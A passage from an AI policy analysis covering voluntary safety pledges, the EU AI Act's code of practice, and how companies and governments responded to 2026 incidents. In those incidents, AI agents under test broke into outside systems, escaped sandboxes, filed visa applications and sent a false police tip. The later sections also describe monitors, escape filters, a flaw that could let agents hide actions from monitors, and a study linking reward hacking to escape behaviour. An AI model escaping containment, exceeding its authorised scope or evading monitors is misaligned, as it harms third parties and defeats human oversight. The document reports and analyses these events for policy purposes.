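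Suppose, with invented figures, that a strict law would provide 10 units of safety and that campaigning for it would take public effort equivalent to 4 units. If companies do nothing, campaigning is worthwhile because the public gains 6 units overall. If companies voluntarily provide 6 units, a law would add only 4, which the effort of campaigning would cancel out, so the public has no reason to campaign. The public is then as well off as if it had campaigned successfully, and the companies avoid the restrictions that would have provided the last 4 units.

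The result depends on how much a campaign costs. If opponents spend so much that campaigning costs the equivalent of 8 units, companies need to offer only 2 units to keep the public from campaigning. Political spending can therefore weaken voluntary measures as well as laws. A frightening incident makes people easier to organise, so companies have to offer more.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested the idea on toxic emissions in American states. Companies cut their emissions faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which suggests the companies were responding to the threat of regulation. But people in those states may also have put pressure on polluters in other ways.

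The model fits some of what AI developers have done. Companies made their promises at the White House and in Seoul when governments were showing strong interest in regulation, and after that interest faded, several weakened their pledges to pause. Anthropic gave the political climate as one of its reasons, though it meant that its pledge had failed to bring about regulation, not that it felt free to relax. The model fits the main outcome less well, because if the companies were trying to offer just enough to avert a law, they failed in three states.

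In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz looked for the same effect in the opinions of voters, activists and government officials. In survey experiments, they randomly varied what participants read about companies' voluntary environmental programmes, then asked about their support for government regulation. Fairly modest programmes reduced the demand for stricter regulation in all three groups. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

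Random assignment makes this good evidence that voluntary programmes can cause people to want less regulation. It is weaker evidence about what happens to an actual bill, because a survey answer is not binding and officials also hear from lobbyists, colleagues and voters. The programmes also concerned pollution, a more familiar danger than advanced AI.

Both sides of the fight over SB 1047 cited companies' voluntary commitments. In its *Floor Alert* (2024), an industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce urged legislators to vote no, called for a national approach, and noted that many of its members had signed the White House commitments. Wiener said that his bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made", as IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reported. The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom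 vetoed it. But his veto message doesn't mention company commitments, and he insisted that safety protocols "must be adopted".

There is therefore no direct sign that voluntary promises caused SB 1047 to fail. They may have affected SB 53 more subtly, by giving legislators an acceptable minimum to settle for. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz's finding about full participation suggests that this effect would be strongest once every major developer had a framework, which was nearly true when California took up SB 53. Nobody has run their experiment on AI laws, though it would be cheap to do.

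Codification and crowding out can happen together, since company practice may make a weak law more likely to pass and a strong one less likely. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the frameworks raised the chance of a law worth 1 unit from 20% to 60% and lowered the chance of a law worth 6 units from 10% to 3%. The gain would be 0.40 units and the loss 0.42, so they would almost cancel out. The balance would improve if the weak law made a stronger one easier to pass later. That happened with automatic brakes, where Congress demanded a stricter standard five years after the carmakers' pledge. Illinois restored independent audits less than a year after California had dropped them, which is early evidence that the first weak law did not prevent a stronger one.

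## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful models to reduce the risks those models pose, regardless of what the developers have promised. It applies to every company that offers such a model in any of the EU's 27 member countries, wherever the company is based. No other binding law on frontier AI covers as much of the market.

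### How general-purpose models entered the law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal regulated AI according to its use, banning a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and setting strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. The first draft contained no rules for general-purpose AI models because they have no single use. These models can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their own products.

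National governments, which negotiate EU laws through the Council, began drafting such rules in 2022 and included them in the version of the law they agreed on that December, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament, which must also approve EU laws, added stricter duties for the models themselves in June 2023.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties on models with self-regulation through company codes of conduct, which would at first carry no penalties. France and Germany had promising developers of their own, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The final agreement, reached that December, kept the binding duties and offered companies a code of practice as one way to meet them.

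The Act entered into force in August 2024. The duties on new models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

The EU therefore took more than five years to get from a proposal to an enforceable law, while safety frameworks spread among the leading American developers in 17 months. Counting from the governments' version, the rules for models took less than four years. Their supporters also had luck that advocates elsewhere can't count on, because ChatGPT made the subject urgent when legislators already had a suitable bill in front of them.

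### Which models and which duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers have extra duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Unlike California, the EU sets no minimum revenue for its main duties.

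A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it. The power to designate matters because developers keep finding ways to train good models with less computing. A common estimate is:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

DeepSeek reported that V3, the open-weight model it released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters (weights) per token (a word or part of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold, so the extra duties would not have applied automatically to V3, one of the strongest open models of its time.

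The developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- keep the model and the computers it runs on adequately secure

Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the ordinary paperwork, but not from these four duties if they pose systemic risk.

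### The code of practice

Words such as "adequately" can be interpreted in many ways, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice that turns the duties into specific steps. It published the code on July 10, 2025, ten weeks after the original date of May 2 (Jackson, 2025, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*). The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter covers the extra duties for the most powerful models.

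A company that follows the safety chapter first writes a framework and gives it to the AI Office. It then looks for systemic risks from each model and must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. It sets risk tiers, tests the model and compares the results with those tiers. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached, according to the text METR quotes.

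The company may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It sends the AI Office a report explaining that judgement. It also has two days to make an initial report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Outlook Business (2025) reported that the company considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list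 either.

Companies may refuse to sign the code, but the Act still applies to them. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way, and the Commission uses the code as its benchmark, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Commission also accepted that signatories might need time to carry out every measure, for example on cybersecurity.

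This arrangement is more robust than the Seoul commitments. When Mistral missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework, it faced few consequences. Now it has to show the AI Office how it manages the risks of any model with systemic risk, even if it withdraws its signature.

### What the code added to company practice

The December 2025 edition of METR's comparison sets twelve companies' safety policies beside the relevant parts of the code and of California's law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks in more detail, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table combines both sets of findings, and its row on incidents also draws on the earlier study of the White House commitments.

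| The code's requirement | Company practice | What the code added |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | In 12 of 12 policies | Little |
| Protection of model weights | In 11 of 12 | Little on paper |
| Capability thresholds | In 9 of 12 | Thresholds must be measurable |
| Stopping if the risk is unacceptable | In 9 of 12 for release and 8 of 12 for development | Little, since companies still set the limit |
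| Assessment of manipulation risks | In 2 of 12 | A new subject for most companies |
| A search for unfamiliar risks | Most companies scored near zero | A new process for most |
| Internal checks on risk decisions | 7 of 12 scored zero on internal audit | New roles for most |
| Tests by outside experts | Some companies used them when they chose to | A duty with limited exceptions |
| Reports of serious incidents to a regulator | 2 of 16 had shown that they shared non-public information with a government | A duty with deadlines |

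The duties in the first four rows mostly codify what companies had already promised, as SB 53 did in California. The duties in the remaining rows go further, and several involve checks on the developer by people who did not build the model. Those checks were the weakest part of Responsible Care and of the AI companies' own frameworks. Companies may not do everything their policies promise, so even a duty they have already accepted could change their conduct if somebody enforces it.

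METR made its count five months after the code came out, so the code may already have influenced some of the practices in the table. In September 2025, Google DeepMind published a new version of its framework that added harmful manipulation, one of the four risks the code requires companies to address. The timing suggests that the code had some influence but does not prove it. However, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed the same code, and METR did not list manipulation among the risks in their policies.

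The requirement for measurable tiers may be one of the more demanding. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to tell whether a risk met that description. Stelling and colleagues also found phrases such as "may consider" attached to decisions as important as pausing development. An outsider cannot show that a company broke a promise worded this way.

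The median framework scored 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, scored 34%. A company that adopted the best practices found across all twelve would score 54%. A regulator could therefore ask for three times as much as the typical company promises while requiring only commitments that at least one company has already made. The scores involve judgement, and they measure whether a commitment is present, not how well it works. One company might also struggle to do everything at once. Even so, the result weakens the complaint that a law stricter than common practice must be unrealistic.

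The code bars signatories from proceeding with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable, but it lets each company decide what is acceptable. Anthropic, a signatory, is still bound by this rule even though it dropped its own pledge to pause in February 2026, seven months after the Commission published the code. The AI Office can question Anthropic's judgement with legal force, which nobody could do under the company's own policy.

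### Effects on developers so far

The clearest effect is that developers now have to notify the Commission of models with systemic risk, and signatories have to send it frameworks and model reports. Much of this goes through a confidential online system, so it helps the regulator but not the journalists and researchers who might spot problems. California's law covers fewer companies but makes more of the material public.

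Public disclosure has changed little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates what 13 developers reveal about their models, concluded that the code was too recent to have affected how much developers disclose, but found signs that it had influenced what they chose to disclose.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, later found almost no difference between companies that had signed and companies that had not. The 18 models from signatories scored 27.6 on average, and the 21 others scored 26.3. Nearly all the difference came from documents such as acceptable-use policies, which a company selling access to its models needs anyway. Signatories were no more open about their training data or computing costs. The comparison is weak evidence about the safety chapter, because it concerns public information and includes many models too small for the extra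 duties.

Companies had to provide summaries of their training data whether or not they had signed, but many gave only sketchy information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). Quite a few companies apparently felt free to neglect this duty during the year when it applied but was not enforced.

There is no well-documented case of a developer delaying or withholding a frontier model because of the Act's rules on models. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026) reported that European authorities waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos, but that the US government had restricted its distribution abroad. There is therefore no visible sign that the rules have kept products from Europeans or stopped a dangerous release.

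Nobody has measured whether the rules have made any model safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls even the effectiveness of company frameworks uncertain, partly because there is little public information and no standard external audits. Estimating the effect of the EU rules would require more public information and standard audits, as well as some idea of what the same companies would have done without the law. That is especially hard to work out because California's rules and the companies' own policies changed during the same period.

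### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now evaluate a model itself, restrict access to it, and fine its developer, as Stan (2026) explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine for most breaches of the model rules is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a regulation that took effect on August 10. The regulation sets out how developers must give the Commission access to their models and how the Commission conducts cases that may end in a fine.

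The AI Office used its powers for the first time on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). It asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators and what they did with the results, and how they monitored models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

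Euractiv reported that companies have a legal duty to answer the notices, although their title, "Simple request for information", makes them sound optional. It also reported that the Commission would send a second request before it could fine a company for not answering. A false or misleading answer can also bring a fine, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026).

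The Commission then turned to the incidents of that summer, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews article cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On November 6, it sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed afterwards.

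Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. But she said the Commission had learned of some from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Developers can report only the incidents they know about, so the duty to report depends on their own monitoring. Even so, the European duty gave a regulator official reports of attacks that California's narrower definition of an incident might not cover.

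By early December 2026, the Commission had not fined any developer or ordered one to change a model under these rules. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. California's attorney general had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack nearly three weeks before the article appeared.

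### Models that stay inside a company

The incidents happened during testing, and the AI Act is mainly a law about products. It exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, warned that this leaves Europeans unprotected. Lawyers have also argued that the exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority.

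The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told the news agency AFP that it can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) carried his comments. Bloomberg's sources described another possible argument, that the incidents show a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument seems stronger if the model, or one built from it, later goes on sale, because the developer then has to show that it managed the risks properly. No court has ruled on the question.

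If a developer used its best model only to speed up its own research, the Act would, on the Commission's reading, apply once the model had escaped and affected Europe. By then, the best time to intervene would have passed. The code helps somewhat, because signatories agree to assess risks during development as well as at release. But SB 53's confidential reports on internal models address the problem more directly.

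### Staff, delays and political pressure

The AI Office has about 125 staff, who also work on matters other than frontier models. Benifei told AFP that this was nowhere near enough. In November, a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims, for example about computing use and test results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

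The AI Office has begun to do this. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing and set up a channel for whistleblowers. It can also hire independent experts to evaluate a model, but the best experts may work for the developers or depend on them for access. The trouble over Mythos suggests that a European regulator may also need Washington's cooperation to examine an American model. An EU official admitted that similar trouble could happen again.

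The delay of other parts of the Act shows that legislators can weaken a law before it takes effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to start, and postponed them to December 2027. It also moved the requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

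The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models or the Commission's power to enforce them. It gave the AI Office more responsibility for AI systems that developers build on their own models. It also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that this ban began to apply on December 2. The law's core rules for frontier models have so far lasted better than the most demanding company pledges, several of which disappeared over the same period.

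In July 2025, dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a longer delay, a two-year pause that would also have covered the model rules. The US government criticised the code when the Commission endorsed it, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. Most frontier developers are American, so almost any serious case could become a trade dispute. *From Code to Compliance*, interface's study of the code, concluded that the code's success would depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it.

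### The reach of the rules outside Europe

Regnier calls the rules "fully fit for purpose" and points out that they have already made developers give regulators information, though he would not say what it was. The argument for the Act's long-term value is stronger, because a developer has to comply if it offers its model in the EU, even if it has no office there. That includes Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, none of which signed the code. A developer could legally avoid the rules only by giving up a market of about 450 million people.

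The Act may also benefit people outside Europe. Training a frontier model is so expensive that developers usually sell much the same model everywhere. If the Act leads a developer to test its model more thoroughly or protect the weights better, customers in other countries get most of the same protection. Filters and monitoring are easier to vary by region, so a developer could apply them only in Europe.

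This wide coverage is the Act's main advantage against harms that people can cause by using whichever model is least protected, but it is also the hardest part to enforce. A fine or a ban would hurt a large American developer with many European customers, but a developer outside Europe that gives its model away may have little income or property there to lose. The Commission also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

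## Company pauses and government responses after the 2026 agent incidents

The attack on Hugging Face was one of several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents that developers were training or testing got into other organisations' computer systems. Agents are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. Companies and governments responded to the same incidents over the same months, which makes it possible to compare how quickly they acted and how far they went.

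### How the incidents came to light

In May and June, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. One of them later drove the attack on Hugging Face, according to OpenAI. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, while the agents were taking a test of hacking skills. AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026) cites a report that nearly 700 agents took part. The agents also hacked four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

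Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30 Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered real computer systems in three incidents, because another company's test environment was connected to the internet when it should not have been. The earliest incident was in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. OpenAI also reported incidents involving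 its models in tests by the institute and by the security company Irregular. By mid-August every major AI developer had reported a recent cyber incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

More incidents emerged in the autumn. Anthropic told the US State Department on October 8 that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form during testing. The department had processed none of them, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). Another Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to police in Philadelphia, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

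| Incident | When it happened | Who brought it to light | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI, which identified its own agents | 3 days after the attack ended |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| An OpenAI research model reaches the internet | September 20 | OpenAI | 5 days at most |
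| An Anthropic model submits visa applications | 1 in May, 19 in August | Anthropic | 5 months for the earliest, 6 to 10 weeks for the others |

A lack of monitoring caused the longest delays. Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. After July, OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The number of known incidents therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly a company looks for them, and a developer that never searched its records might look safer than one that did.

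### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company announced the pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Mia Glaese, who leads its safety and alignment work, said that OpenAI was "very far from everything running back to normal", Forkast reported. Ten days later the company restarted the large run. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1, according to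 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI slowed development of GPT-6 Astra, its next main model, for a reason separate from the Hugging Face attack, in which Astra took no part. On August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. The framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official confirming that OpenAI had volunteered this information to the government. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

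OpenAI's delay of Astra is some of the best evidence that a safety framework can make a company postpone a valuable product. Astra came out of the company's largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But the delay was short. OpenAI concluded by September 1 that Astra had reached the critical level and that its safeguards were good enough, and it released the model two days later.

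On September 20 an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. By September 25 the company had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on October 1, so the pause lasted at most 11 days. It did not announce the resumption until October 23, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

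OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had intended to release to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by the third week of November, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* noted, so customers had a newer model within about seven weeks of the start of October.

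The pauses were brief, but the safeguards OpenAI added during them may last longer. It isolated risky work from the internet more strictly and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous main model. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. That is close to the burden of Anthropic's first biological filters, and much more than a company would need to accept under Karnofsky's argument. A serious incident seems to have made OpenAI willing to give up more usefulness for safety.

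### Anthropic's narrower pause

Axios reported on August 19 that Anthropic had portrayed itself as not needing a pause like OpenAI's because its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also paused some work.

Anthropic stopped outside organisations from testing the hacking abilities of its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own tests. Both kinds of testing had resumed by August 31. Before restarting its own tests, Anthropic installed a filter that blocks a model's attempts to escape and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check that each test environment was sealed, state clearly which systems the model could access, and monitor the model continuously.

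The company had also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a set of simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives rewards. Most of this training had resumed by August 31, though some environments still needed a manual review or a better filter.

| Company action | What it covered | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | 2 weeks, with the largest planned run on hold until August 28 |
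| OpenAI's Astra slowdown | Parts of one model's development and its release | About 4 weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days at most |
| OpenAI's shelved release | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |
| Anthropic's halted tests | Hacking tests of unreleased models | Until August 31 at the latest |
| Anthropic's training pause | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some |

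Some of Anthropic's largest changes came before the incidents. In April it froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of those environments, including tasks that a model could cheat on. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* listed this transfer among the company's responses to the incidents, but most teams had met their goals by early summer. Anthropic says that in this earlier effort it overlooked the safety of test environments, particularly those run by other organisations.

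Anthropic also investigated whether cheating in training makes models more dangerous. It trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, then put it in simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several publicly available Claude models, did not misbehave as much. Anthropic designed the simulations, and it doesn't claim that cheating was the only cause of the real incidents. But the result points to a practical way to reduce the risk, which a regulator would have struggled to discover without access to the company's training environments.

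### Who decided that it was safe to resume

OpenAI set its own conditions for restarting the large training run. *Path to Astra* does not name any outside body that confirmed the company had met them. Nobody outside the company had the power to delay the restart the way a nuclear regulator can delay a reactor's.

OpenAI did publish some of its evidence. It had built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, and gave models a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that protect customers, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also found that Astra was far more likely to stay within its authorised scope. Within a month, however, it had to shelve the next version of Astra for failing to stay within scope. Good results for one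 model evidently do not guarantee good behaviour in the next, even when the same company trains both within a few months.

Two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, reported on October 22 that they had also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

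Anthropic restarted most of its work before anyone outside the company had reviewed its incidents. On August 31 it was still planning a review with METR, which had already published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Investigating what went wrong is useful, but it does not replace checking that the repairs work. Both companies gave reviewers access voluntarily and could resume work without the reviewers' approval.

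### What governments did

Government action took longer to begin. In early September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed both companies in mid-October. The subpoenas came about 12 weeks after OpenAI identified its agents as the probable attackers.

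The FTC wants documents on the incidents and on the companies' safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. It also plans to question their top executives, according to Engadget. As in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, a company's public assurances could be used against it. Eight other state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws, shortly before the subpoenas became public. None of these cases relies on a rule about how developers should train or test a model, because federal law has no such rule.

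The White House chose a voluntary agreement. On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which each company would set up strong internal controls, form a team to run them, hire an independent auditor, and create a board committee to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

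Although a president signed the accord, it is a set of company-level measures because a company that ignores it faces no penalty. It goes further than the White House commitments of 2023 by requiring outside auditors, and officials are following its progress. On December 3, officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, 2026, and adopt minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date. If they keep to the schedule, they will have auditors at least a year before Illinois's law requires annual audits, though nobody can yet tell how thorough the audits will be.

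Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to coordinate federal policy (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the Force, which has 120 days, until early 2027, to make recommendations. No statute gives it authority, according to Stan (*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

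After the visa applications came to light, the Force announced that AI companies had a national security obligation to report such incidents and repair the damage. It did not name a penalty or say how it would enforce this. A week later, the Force had yet to develop the reporting process that Clayton described, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). A company might well obey an instruction from the head of US intelligence, but an instruction with no stated penalty is closer to official pressure than to regulation.

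Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. Such a body would resemble the nuclear operators' institute, but the Force would need new legal powers to act as its backstop.

The incidents also became a subject of diplomacy. On September 25 the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) linked to a report that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for safeguards. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but it does not limit what either country's developers may build.

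The companies acted within days, while the first significant federal steps came about ten weeks after OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. Companies also made all the known changes to how models are trained and tested. But the documented pauses cover only two developers, whose managers could end them at will. The subpoenas, the lawsuits and the European Commission's inquiry were still under way in early December, and the companies cannot end any of them on their own.

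### Two views of the race

The pauses were short partly because each company feared falling behind. Karnofsky argues that a withdrawal by one developer would change little because too many of its rivals want to race.

Karnofsky explained his reasoning to 80,000 Hours with the example of littering. One person who litters does little harm, but everyone would be better off if all the people who think alike stopped. He accepts this argument for littering but not for AI, because his decision to leave the race would be almost unrelated to the decisions of people who do not share his fears. He suspects some of them would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business ever.

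Anthropic leans towards the opposing view, that the race is a coordination problem an agreement could solve. In its August post, it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. The mechanism has to be verifiable because a developer would want proof that its rivals had slowed down, and lawful because antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to hold back their products.

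A hypothetical example shows why the disagreement matters. Two developers each choose whether to race or slow down. The table shows how much one of them, the rival, values each outcome under each view.

| Outcome | Rival that would prefer a joint slowdown | Rival that wants to race |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 2 |
| Only the rival races | 4 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 3 |
| Only the rival slows down | 1 | 1 |

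Either kind of rival will race if nothing binds it, because racing is worth more to it whatever the other developer does. The rival that would prefer a joint slowdown has a reason to sign an agreement, since it gains 1 unit if both developers slow down instead of racing. It would gain 1 unit by cheating, so a penalty slightly larger than that would deter cheating. The rival that wants to race would refuse to sign, because signing loses it 1 unit. Even if a law bound it, it would gain 3 units by breaking the rules, so the penalty would have to be about three times as large.

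If Karnofsky is right about the developers, voluntary coordination to slow down will fail, and a slowdown will require a law with severe penalties.

### What rivals did during the pauses

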